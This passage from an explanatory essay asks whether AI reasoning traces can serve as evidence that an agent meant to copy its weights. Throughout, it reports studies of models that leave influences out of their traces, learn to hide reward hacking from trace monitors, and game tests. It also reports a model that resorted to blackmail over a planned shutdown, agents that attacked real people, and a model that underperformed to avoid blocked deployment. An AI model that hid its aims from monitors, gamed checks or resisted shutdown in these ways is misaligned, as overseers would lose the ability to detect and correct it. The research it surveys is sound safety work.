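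One possible explanation is that the model wrote out the difficult part of the diagnosis and silently factored in the patient's sex at the end. Bürger and colleagues tested this by taking reasoning the model had written without the fact and adding the fact only when the model answered. This reproduced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have occurred while the model was writing, with the fact affecting the reasoning without being discussed in it. The researchers suspect that models will stop omitting a factor only when using it requires many consecutive steps devoted mainly to it. That is still a hypothesis, although Emmons and colleagues' near-perfect detection rates probably came from tasks like that. The study by Bürger and colleagues used benign tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, which are small by current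 standards.

Bürger and colleagues conclude that their method can establish that a fact influenced at least about a fifth of a model's correct answers, but can't identify which ones. A court can therefore use a rate of omission to decide how much weight to give a clean trace in general, but not to show that a particular trace omitted something.

### Traces that offer an innocent explanation

The developer's trace contains remarks about disk space, and a plausible innocent reason can help the defence more than no stated reason. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked the records of another that had broken the rules of a simulated security exercise. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also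 saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison covered or why the monitor did worse, and the institute warns that related models may share blind spots. Other experiments have found that reading the trace helps. Still, it would be prudent to have somebody assess the actions before they see the agent's reasons.

Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, similarly found that innocent-sounding reasoning misleads monitors most when the actions alone look unremarkable. The authorised backup in the hypothetical dispute is a strong example of such an action.

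Investigators can sometimes test an innocent explanation by changing the facts it relies on. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes one such test. During an evaluation, agents running on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure a human into approving it. The agents' explanation was that the targets were simulated. The institute recreated the situation and edited the model's summary of its work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. The model kept concluding that its targets were simulated, and it never made the opposite mistake of treating a simulated target as real.

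This resembles the test for intentions that Ward and colleagues proposed. If the model was willing to attack only because it believed it was in a simulation, strong evidence against that belief should have made attacks rarer. The model may have distrusted the edited summary, which is hard to rule out in a test environment. But it sometimes agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked anyway, which distrust alone doesn't explain very well.

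### How far a clean trace lowers the odds

The table gives the likelihood ratios for a clean trace that follow from these results, where the accusation is that a hidden influence affected the model's output. The hint-test ratios rest on the assumption that a model that ignored a hint never claims to have used it. The last column is calculated from even prior odds that the accusation is true.

| Test | Influenced runs that look clean | Likelihood ratio | Probability of influence after a clean trace |
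|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most reward-hacking environments | over 98% | over 0.98 | over 49% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 0.75 | 43% |
| Anthropic, DeepSeek R1 | 61% | 0.61 | 38% |
| Young, Seed-1.6-Flash | 60.3% | 0.60 | 38% |
| Young, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 10.1% | 0.10 | 9% |
| METR, o3 as detector | 0.7% | 0.007 | 0.7% |

A clean trace can thus be almost no evidence of innocence or nearly conclusive evidence of it, depending on the model, the influence and the reader. These numbers come from quizzes and maths problems, so they can't be applied directly to a real case, but they show that quoting the 25% figure on its own would be misleading.

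The figures also don't show how often an innocent model produces an incriminating trace. Hint experiments discard every run in which the hint had no effect, so they measure only how often a model that used the hint fails to mention it. A government whose agent wrote "I'll copy my weights out" therefore gains little by citing Chen's team to show that traces are unreliable. It would need evidence that models write such things without meaning them.

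How much a clean trace shows depends mostly on what the agent would have had to do. Suppose it is accused of choosing the less secure of two approved backup servers to make its weights easier to steal. It could make that choice in one word, and a preference could influence the choice just as the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis. A trace that doesn't mention security is therefore hardly evidence of innocence.

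Suppose an agent is accused of planning to move its weights out over three days. It would have had to find credentials, split the files into pieces small enough to avoid an alarm, and keep track of which pieces it had sent. If the model can't do that without notes, and the complete trace for those days contains none, the agent probably had no such plan. The accuser would have to argue that the notes were somewhere else, perhaps in a file or in messages to another agent, or that the model had learned in training to keep such plans out of its trace.

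The argument changes if server logs prove that the agent carried out all those steps. The developer then has to explain why they are missing from the trace, and the first thing to check is whether the trace is complete.

In either case, the defence can use METR's method to support its claim that the plan required written reasoning. It can give the same model the same task a hundred times without letting it write out any reasoning. If the model fails every time, the clean trace deserves real weight, provided the testers tried hard to get it to succeed. The developer benefits if the model fails, so someone else should run the test.

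## Does a stated aim show a real aim?

A trace can also mislead by including a forbidden aim that the model isn't pursuing. The model may be considering an option it later rejects, playing a role, repeating someone else's words, or responding to what it believes is a test. A reader may also misunderstand the trace's wording. Developers and researchers have published examples of most of these, nearly all from tests.

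### Options that a model rejects

*Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examines traces from a version of o3 that had not yet had safety training. The study was done by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one test, the instructions forbade the model to use code for intermediate calculations. The model considered using code anyway, wondered whether anyone could know, realised that its tool calls would be visible, and concluded, "Better abide by 'don't write code'". An accuser who quoted only the middle of that passage could make the model seem to be planning to break the rule in secret. The whole passage shows it deciding to comply, although only because it expected to be caught. That reason isn't a breach, though it should worry anyone who plans to run the model unwatched.

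A model can reason about an action far more often than it attempts it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, covers a set of very hard hacking exercises. In just under 4% of runs, Astra's trace included reasoning about whether other agents were present and could be contacted. In 0.2% of runs, Astra arguably tried to contact one, or roughly one attempt for every twenty traces that contained the idea.

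A model may also start something and then undo it. OpenAI gave Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, and used a monitor to look for cheating in the traces. The monitor wrongly marked some honest runs as suspicious because the model had tried a hack and then reverted it. In such a case, an adjudicator needs to see the rest of the trace and the final state of the files.

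### Assigned parts and borrowed words

A well-known blackmail test shows how hard it can be to tell a motive from a performance. The prompt tells the model that it is Alex, an AI at a consulting firm. Alex reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. The prompt also advises Alex to think about what the situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. One reasoning trace contains the sentence "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". That could be the model's reason for blackmailing the executive, or it could be a line that a character in this story would be expected to produce.

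*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their subjects and relied too much on anecdotes. A single striking line quoted from a model's chain of thought is also an anecdote.

There seems to be no well-documented case of investigators mistaking fiction in a trace for a real plan. The closest parallel is OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts in five months, and many came from staff deliberately provoking the agents. Role-play is also a weak excuse when the model has real tools. If a model playing a rogue AI runs a working command to copy its weights, it has still copied them, and the role explains only where the aim came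 from.

A stated aim can also come from an instruction that the reader never sees. OpenAI tested Astra by telling it to carry out secret sabotage, such as transferring protected weights, during ordinary coding work. The testers deleted that instruction from the record they gave the monitor. Anyone else who read that record would see an agent that had apparently decided on its own to steal weights. Astra really was pursuing the aim, but its testers had supplied it, so an adjudicator should insist on seeing the complete prompt.

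An aim stated in a model's reasoning can also come from other agents. In a different OpenAI test, a message board contained instructions to disclose private information and approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, so in about a third of runs it engaged without obeying. A trace from one of those runs could easily repeat a forbidden instruction that the model never adopted.

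In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson investigated a case of real deception by DeepSeek's R1. They had written earlier behaviour into the model's history, and concluded that R1 deceived to stay consistent with it. The other models they studied did not do this.

A user could even prompt a model to write an incriminating sentence in its reasoning. When a user told Astra to think about anything except the question, it filled its reasoning trace with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. A hostile user might similarly get a model to write about escaping, which would be an easy way to frame its operator.

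### Words that a reader misconstrues

In their work on scheming, OpenAI and Apollo found words in models' chains of thought that didn't have their ordinary meanings. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that "watchers" often meant human overseers, and that "fudge" and "cunning" tended to accompany rule-breaking. "Illusions" and "overshadow" had no stable meaning and often appeared in phrases such as "disclaim illusions".

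The meanings of words can also change during training. In the o3 traces, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to overseers or scoring systems outside the story the model had been given. The model also used "Redwood", part of the name of the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything related to evaluation or deception. An investigator who took the name literally might conclude that an agent knew who was testing it.

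Researchers disagree about whether the strangest chain-of-thought passages serve a function. In the discussion of *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a LessWrong post, one commenter compares o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" to a language drifting because nothing kept it close to normal English. Another replies that the repetitive strings came mostly from safety training, but that the individual terms had already acquired real meanings. Participants also disagree about how far other companies' models share the problem. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1 and QwQ often wrote illegible passages before giving coherent answers, while Claude models' reasoning was more readable.

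An adjudicator who finds an odd phrase in a trace should check how the same version of the model uses it in hundreds of unrelated traces. Dictionaries and traces from earlier versions won't help much.

### Removing the sentence and running the model again

Reading can suggest an innocent explanation, but investigators need an experiment to find out whether a sentence contributed to what followed. Because software picks each token partly at random, the same model can continue the same trace in many ways. Investigators can exploit this:

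1. Cut the trace just after the suspicious sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and count how often the forbidden act follows.
2. Cut it just before the sentence and do the same, so that the model writes something new in its place.
3. Check whether the new continuations express the same idea later on, since models often return to an idea that someone has removed.
4. Compare the rates.

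In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how sentences in a model's reasoning affect the outcome of the blackmail test. They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. They sorted the sentences into types, such as identifying leverage, making a plan, and expressing self-preservation. For each type, they measured how many times they had to intervene before the idea stayed out of the trace, and how much the outcome changed once it was gone.

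Self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Removing them barely changed the distribution of outcomes, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means no change. For a yes-or-no choice near even odds, that is a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatened to expose the affair, had more effect and were harder to remove.

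So the sentence about survival, which looks most damning in court, had almost no effect. This doesn't prove that self-preservation played no part, because the emails announcing the wipe were still in the prompt and could have influenced the model directly. Macar and colleagues call theirs a null finding, acknowledge that they did not look inside the network, and studied self-preservation in only one scenario. It would still be sensible for investigators to give more weight to concrete plans than to stated motives.

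The source of the replacement sentence also affects the result. Macar and colleagues compared replacements that were handwritten or borrowed from other traces with ones the model itself generated at that point. The handwritten and borrowed replacements had almost no effect, while the model's own had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. Handwritten text often doesn't fit the surrounding reasoning, so the model ignores or soon overrides it. A defence expert who swapped in a handwritten sentence and saw no change could therefore wrongly report that the original sentence had no effect.

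### A worked case

Suppose investigators test the agent in the hypothetical dispute in this way, with simulated servers. It copies its weights out in 62 of 100 continuations that include the sentence, but in only 8 of 100 without the sentence or any equivalent. These figures are invented. The difference is 54 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the two sets of runs are otherwise comparable, at least 54 of the 62 copies, or 87%, depended on the sentence, so the text was part of a working plan.

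Keeping only continuations that never return to the idea may bias the comparison by selecting runs in which the agent was already moving toward a different plan. Investigators should also report the rate for all continuations from before the sentence. If that rate were 58 in 100 because the agent kept rewriting the same plan, removing the sentence once would have made little difference, but the aim would look more firmly established.

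The result also wouldn't show that the aim mattered, rather than some other information in the sentence. "I'll copy my weights to the backup host before they shut me down" contains both an aim and a destination. Investigators could have the model generate replacements that mention the host but treat copying to it as forbidden. If the agent still copied its weights in about 60 runs, the reminder about the host probably made the difference. The experiment also can't identify who supplied the aim, since an instruction in the prompt could produce the same counts of 62 and 8.

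In the accused run, the agent made only an authorised backup. This is consistent with the rerun results, since 38 of the 100 continuations with the sentence didn't end in copying either. The accuser could fairly argue that the agent had an active plan and that the harmless outcome was partly luck, but the reruns would still not show that any copying took place in the accused run.

Other results would help the defence more. If the rates were 62 with the sentence and 60 without it, the sentence would have little effect on the act, but the agent would be dangerous for some other reason. If the rates were 3 and 2, the sentence would again have little effect and the act would be rare, which is about the best result the defence could get from this test.

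### Changing the situation

When a sentence in the reasoning trace turns out not to have affected the agent's action, investigators can look for the real cause by changing the agent's environment. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper, recommends reading the trace for hypotheses and then testing them this way, because a worrying action may result from mere confusion.

Aditya and Gerson tested Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. They asked it to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar, and left a legal file showing that the company's main client used its product to spy on ethnic minorities. The model added a warning to investors in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the file's contents with something mundane, the rate fell to zero. Removing only the ethical content cut the rate to 35%. This was about three times the effect of any other single change, but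 ethics wasn't the reason the model cited most often. Lowering the rate to about 3% required several changes together.

The model's reasons were therefore not meaningless, but how often they appeared was a poor guide to how much they mattered. Aditya and Gerson also admit that it can be hard to know what else a change to the environment has altered. A commenter on *Why Did My Model Do That?* warns against assuming that such results for one model hold for another, and urges equal caution before concluding that a model is misaligned or that it is just confused.

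### "I thought it was a test"

An agent might write that an outside server is probably simulated, and then copy its weights there. One argument for excusing the agent is that it didn't aim at the prohibited result. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a factual mistake is a defence if it means the person lacked the required state of mind. For example, an actor who fatally stabs a colleague with what he thinks is a stage knife has not killed on purpose. Another argument is that developers need to run tests in which agents may try to escape, and they would run fewer if every attempt inside a fake network counted as a breach.

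But the agent may be wrong that its environment is simulated, and then real weights end up on a real server. The UK AI Security Institute, in its contribution to the Astra report, notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting out of bounds. If this belief always counted as an excuse, one sentence in a trace would also be enough to avoid responsibility.

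It is often unclear whether a model believes it is being tested. OpenAI found that models used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably and switched between stated beliefs. In one test, the researchers told o3 that it was being evaluated and varied whether a high or a low score would block its deployment. Over the course of training, o3's mentions of evaluation increased only when a high score would block deployment, which gave the model a reason to underperform. A model's statements about being tested may therefore depend partly on what it stands to gain.

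Even if a model sincerely believes that its situation is a test or a simulation, that belief may not explain what it did. Aditya and Gerson distinguish evaluation awareness, where a model works out what is being tested and adjusts to it, from simulation awareness, where it only notices that the setting looks artificial. Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically in runs that mentioned a test and runs that didn't. In the scheming study, Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, reports that removing the belief increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour, which is the opposite of what this defence needs (*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, 2025). A model that suspects a test of its honesty has a reason to behave well, whereas one that thinks its hacking target is imaginary may see no reason to hold back.

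In the institute's own simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The large drop suggests that many of the attacks depended on unclear rules, whatever Astra believed about the targets. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its behavior.

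An agent's belief that its target is simulated should count under a red line that requires purpose if the agent would act differently without that belief. Investigators can check this as the institute did with Mythos 5, by giving the agent strong evidence that the target is real. If an agent wrote "probably simulated" and went ahead without checking, its conduct fits recklessness better than purpose. The belief shouldn't count under a duty to prevent agents from escaping, because the operator has failed in that duty whatever the agent believed.

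### How often do monitors accuse innocent agents?

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of innocent runs it flags. No one appears to have published this rate for detecting a prohibited aim in traces, but several related figures exist.

| Monitor | Published result | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, reading traces and actions | 77% of flags matched two known hacks | Other flags may have caught different hacks |
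| *Beyond Content Safety*, its own monitor | Flagged 1.04% of 193 clean traces | It looks for reasoning errors, not aims |
| *Beyond Content Safety*, a rival method | Flagged 84.46% of the same traces | It also looks for errors |
| OpenAI, simulated coding work by Astra | 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks | Serious flags mostly concern actions |

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor another OpenAI model during training. The monitor caught 95% of two widespread forms of cheating when it had the reasoning trace, and 60% when it had only the actions. The 77% in the table is the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that were correct. It can't be converted into a false-positive rate without knowing how many runs involved no cheating. The precision figure is probably too low, because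 the monitor was looking for any kind of cheating and the researchers counted only those two forms.

*Beyond Content Safety* (2026) reports an actual false-positive rate of 1.04%, but that is only two of 193 traces, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.7%. The rival method's rate on the same traces was 84.46%, which shows that a monitor's flag means little until someone has tested that particular monitor.

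Even if all 34 serious flags in OpenAI's figures were mistakes, the monitor would have wrongly flagged only about 0.06% of tasks. OpenAI also has a higher severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and outside synthetic tests every flag at that level has been a false positive. A good monitor could have the same record, because if no agent has had such a plan, every flag for one must be false. But OpenAI was judging its own models when it called these flags false, and an opposing government would want to see the flagged traces.

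Someone who searches enough text will find even rare errors. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring has covered tens of millions of runs. If innocent agents wrote something incriminating once in 100,000 runs, a search of 20 million would turn up 200 examples, and an accuser could choose the worst. A party that submits a trace as evidence should therefore disclose how many it searched.

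Testers could measure the missing rate fairly directly by giving the same version of the agent 3,000 ordinary backup jobs, with no instruction or incentive to escape, and counting the traces that mention copying weights out. If no trace did, the true rate for such jobs would probably be below 0.1%. In the earlier invented example, 40% of guilty runs contained the sentence, so the sentence's likelihood ratio would rise from 20 to at least 400. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 400 would make an escape attempt about 29% likely.

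## What happens when bad reasoning is penalised?

Training can change how often a guilty agent writes about its aim. A developer could push the 40% in that calculation close to zero while the agent kept copying weights as often as before. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that this can happen with a milder kind of misconduct, cheating on programming tests.

### The OpenAI experiments

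Baker's team first watched the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model had to add features to software so that all the project's unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) passed. It found two shortcuts that worked on almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them.

The monitor, GPT-4o, was a much weaker programmer than the agent. Reading the trace helped it much more with early exits, where it caught 93% with the trace and 40% without, than with skipped tests, where it caught 97% with the trace and 80% without. The agent often stated its plan plainly, writing for example that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the result instead. The researchers used the monitor's flags to find and repair the faults that made cheating possible.

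They then trained a less advanced model on tasks they had made easy to cheat on. They instructed the agent not to edit the tests but did nothing to prevent it from doing so. They counted a run as cheating if the code passed the tests as the agent had left them but failed the original tests. This time the monitor read only the trace. By halfway through training, it was catching nearly every cheat.

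Finally, Baker and colleagues made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that the agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The new agent produced more honest solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. They call this obfuscated reward hacking. In one published example, the agent discusses several plausible causes of a bug and then rewrites the test so that it can't fail.

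Anyone who looked at the edited test would have spotted that cheat, so the result doesn't show that the agent could fool a monitor with full access. Baker and colleagues also think more complicated cheating may be harder to do without writing about it.

### Why the behaviour survives

The monitor's penalty is based on the agent's text, so the agent can avoid it by changing either the text or its behaviour. The following rewards are invented but follow the rule Baker's team used. In this example, an honest attempt passes the tests 30% of the time and cheating always passes.

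| What the agent does | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest solution | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

Without the monitor, the agent gains nothing by leaving its plans to cheat out of its reasoning. When the monitor is added, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, but silent cheating earns the most. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what an agent already does some of the time, and an agent used to writing out its plans may rarely cheat silently at first. The penalty would then push it towards honest work until it had happened to cheat silently often enough to learn to do so.

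The experiments fit this account. Early in training, Baker's penalised agent was better than the unpenalised one, and the trouble began about a quarter of the way through. To stop at the right moment, a developer would need a way to count cheats without relying on the trace, which Baker's team had only because it had designed the tasks. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommended that developers apply no strong pressure to traces and treat even light pressure with "extreme caution". A separate model can write a presentable summary for users who want to see the reasoning.

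Applying the penalty to the network's activations instead of its text may not help. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that models trained against activation-based deception detectors may learn to evade those too.

### Which kinds of training damage traces?

Some rewards applied to a reasoning trace leave it just as useful to a monitor. If a developer rewards an agent for reasoning in capital letters, for example, the agent can still cheat and say so in capitals. A reward for sound reasoning steps may even make traces more informative, if those steps are also how the agent reaches a good answer. But a penalty for mentioning cheating can make the trace less useful when cheating earns the agent more reward, because the agent cannot describe what it is doing and also avoid the penalty.

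Researchers have tested this prediction by training models to plant backdoors in code and to keep track of coin flips. Monitors became less effective only when the reward for the trace conflicted with the reward for the result. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, which may be why some earlier experiments found no decline in monitoring. By this reasoning, penalising an agent for writing about escape would harm monitoring most if another part of its training rewarded getting round restrictions.

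Traces can stop revealing cheating even when bad reasoning isn't penalised. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight Qwen models on three tasks with loopholes. In a maths task, the grader accepted any negative number as correct. In another, the model had to translate theorems into the proof language Lean and could get full marks for a trivial statement. On both tasks, the traces stopped revealing the cheating even when only the answer affected the reward. The model wrote plausible working and then gave an answer that used the loophole. These loopholes take almost no planning, so the model probably never needed to write about them.

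Adding a penalty from a monitor made things worse on all three tasks. On the third, a programming task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learned to get past the monitor and went back to cheating.

A penalty can also affect text it was not aimed at. In *learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, researchers gave two small Qwen models multiple-choice questions with leaked information about which answer would score well. They told the models to ignore the leak but rewarded them for using it. Some runs penalised any mention of the leak in the trace, while others penalised it only in the summary written for the user. In both cases, the models learned to use the leak without mentioning it in their reasoning. They did the same on tasks outside their training, including one where a user held a dangerous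 medical belief.

The published graphs show the clearest of four runs, and the habit carried over less reliably when the leak appeared in ordinary prose. The post therefore shows that this can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it does in commercial training. Still, developers routinely train their models on how final answers read, so a company could make its models' reasoning traces less reliable as evidence without grading the traces themselves.

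Developers also face pressure to shorten traces, because shorter ones cost less to produce. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, adds that traces may drift away from readable language as reinforcement learning replaces training on text that people wrote or judged. Baker and colleagues also worry about their own repairs, because fixing only the faults that a monitor reveals will tend to leave the cheating that it misses, although they had not seen this happen.

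### Repairing a damaged trace

Some of the damage is reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a Qwen model that cheated on 86.3% of programming tasks, while a monitor reading its traces caught 1.4% of the cheats. They gave it further training with a reward for traces that made its own output predictable. For each prompt the model writes several traces and outputs, and each pair earns

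reward = log P(output | prompt, its own trace) − log [average of P(output | prompt, trace) over all the traces]

divided by the length of the output. As an invented example, suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after three others. The average is 0.25, so the reward before the division is log(0.8 / 0.25), or about 1.16. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because reading the right trace would tell a monitor nothing extra. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

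The researchers also limited how much the model's actions after a given trace could change, to stop it from inventing a private code. Cheating fell to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats while wrongly flagging 3.9% of the runs without cheating. Before these measures, it had flagged 2.9% of the runs without cheating, twice the rate for cheating ones, so a flag was weak evidence of *innocence*, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.5. Afterwards the ratio was about 10, though the monitor still missed more than three fifths of the remaining cheats.

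### Developers who graded traces by accident

OpenAI advises against grading traces and Anthropic says it generally avoids doing so, but both have done it by mistake. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its grader models could read the traces of the models they were scoring. It found this by building a system to scan its past training runs for the problem.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's evidence that the accidental grading did no substantial harm. Access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training, and it gave the same result when OpenAI repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI also deliberately applied pressure to traces in experiments, nearly all of which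 had more affected samples than any released model. The properties it examined did not change.

The reviewer mostly agreed, and said that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about things that a model would rarely write. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training attempts. If the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader penalised it each time, only about 15 in every million training attempts would teach the model to keep the goal out of its trace. Even if the model learned this, the measure of monitorability might not change, because the rest of its reasoning would read as before.

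The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the mistake had suppressed something like this. OpenAI staff also thought it unlikely, but could not share their reasons. OpenAI keeps the size of the training confidential, but it may have been so large that even fifteen millionths of it exceeds the amount used in almost any published experiment. A red-line dispute would probably concern this sort of rare sentence. The reviewer adds that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI was choosing what to report, and a rival government would presumably assume this.

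Anthropic has reported larger exposures and drawn weaker conclusions. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a few science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

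Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. An unrelated error exposed under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's traces were exposed because Anthropic was unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this. In August, Webull carried a report that Anthropic had found leakage in at least 2.7% of episodes for its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and aimed to get below 0.1%.

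These accidents may not be the main cause of any damage. One Redwood author guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning traces than OpenAI's do, chiefly because they don't separate thinking from answering very sharply, so training on answers also affects the thinking. Anthropic points to inheritance from older models. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older models, which had learned from still older ones, and some of the earliest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. An investigator who checked only the latest training run would miss those earlier incentives.

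### The incentive to train traces clean

Developers have so far penalised bad reasoning by mistake, but a treaty could give them a reason to do it deliberately. If a sentence about copying weights can lead to sanctions, an easy way to avoid them is to train the model not to write such sentences. Baker's experiment suggests that the copying might continue anyway. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* makes the similar point that customers or regulators may give developers an incentive to train away the appearance of harmful intent. This incentive is the best argument against using traces as evidence at all, because the training would remove both the adjudicator's evidence and a warning for the developer's own engineers.

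The policy would also do the most harm to developers that are open about their problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an August 2026 review, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic disclosed a lot of information it didn't have to, some of it alarming. A company that expected a rival government to quote its disclosures against it would probably publish less.

Developers have reasons to keep traces readable. Baker's team, for example, used them to find faults in an ongoing training run. The threat of having to withdraw a flagship model could outweigh that benefit, though a modest fine might not.

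### Rules against training on traces

One response is to ban such penalties. The ban would need careful wording, because reinforcement learning shapes the trace even when it rewards only the result. A workable version might prohibit rewards that depend on what the trace contains, except in repair methods like the one Anwar and colleagues tested.

Inspectors could check much of this from training records. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the grader received. If the grader had seen the reasoning trace in 8% of episodes, the chance of finding none of them would be about 1 in 4,000. If it had seen the trace in 0.01% of episodes, inspectors would find none 99% of the time. For exposure that rare, Redwood suggests an automated test that alters only the trace and checks whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that Anthropic could have built a process to catch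 most faulty set-ups in a couple of person-weeks.

The ban wouldn't cover inherited habits, pressure to write less or penalties on final answers. Drafters could also require that a monitor reading the traces still catch a set share of planted misbehaviour. That would detect broad damage to the traces, but a model that had only stopped mentioning one rare goal could pass.

The treaty could also make grading traces a breach, whether or not the model ever does anything wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer sees a 10% chance that an incriminating trace will one day cost it $100 million. Training the model to produce clean traces would save the developer $10 million on average. If inspectors would catch this half the time, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to remove the incentive. Such a breach would also be easier to prove than a model's purpose, because the evidence is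 reward code and training logs.

Under a strict version of this rule, OpenAI would have put itself in breach by looking for its own mistake, and another developer might decide not to look. To avoid this, the treaty could adopt the levels of culpability in the *Model Penal Code*. It could reserve heavy penalties for developers that grade traces purposely or knowingly, and require those that do it by accident to report and repair the damage.

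### Limits on use, and the cockpit recorder

Drafters could instead restrict how others may use a trace that a developer has disclosed. A regulator might be allowed to order repairs or open an investigation based on the trace, but not to impose a sanction on that evidence alone. Developers would then have less to fear from a readable trace.

Civil aviation has a similar arrangement for cockpit voice recordings. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating accidents. Under these rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The state conducting the investigation may not release the recordings for other purposes unless an authority it has designated decides that the benefits of release outweigh the likely harm to this and future investigations. States must also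 keep the audio from the public. The reasoning is that crews and airlines will cooperate more fully if what they reveal is not readily used to punish them.

The comparison with cockpit voice recorders supports the idea that a legal system can protect a record to keep it informative without banning it from court altogether. It is weaker in other respects. Pilots have privacy and careers to protect, whereas a model has neither, so the protection would go to a company. A cockpit recording also stays informative when pilots watch their words, because they must still talk to each other to fly the aircraft and the recorder picks up alarms and engine noise. A developer, by contrast, can alter what a model writes across millions of training attempts. Erasing a cockpit recording leaves an obvious gap, but a model trained to omit something still produces a fluent trace that looks complete.

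Air accident investigators also have wreckage, radar tracks and a separate flight data recorder, and they seldom need the voice recording to establish that an accident happened. In the dispute over the authorised backup, the trace is the only sign that anything was wrong. The annex is also mainly about learning from accidents, whereas a red line that depends on purpose is about deliberate acts from the start. If air accident investigators come to suspect a deliberate attack, they have to inform the security authorities.

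A treaty could still adopt the separation between the two kinds of inquiry. A safety body would read traces in confidence and order repairs, and an adjudicator would receive the traces only if disclosure was judged to do more good than harm. If disclosure was usually refused, however, the adjudicator would usually have to judge a harmless-looking backup from the server logs alone.

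## How readable are the traces of current models?

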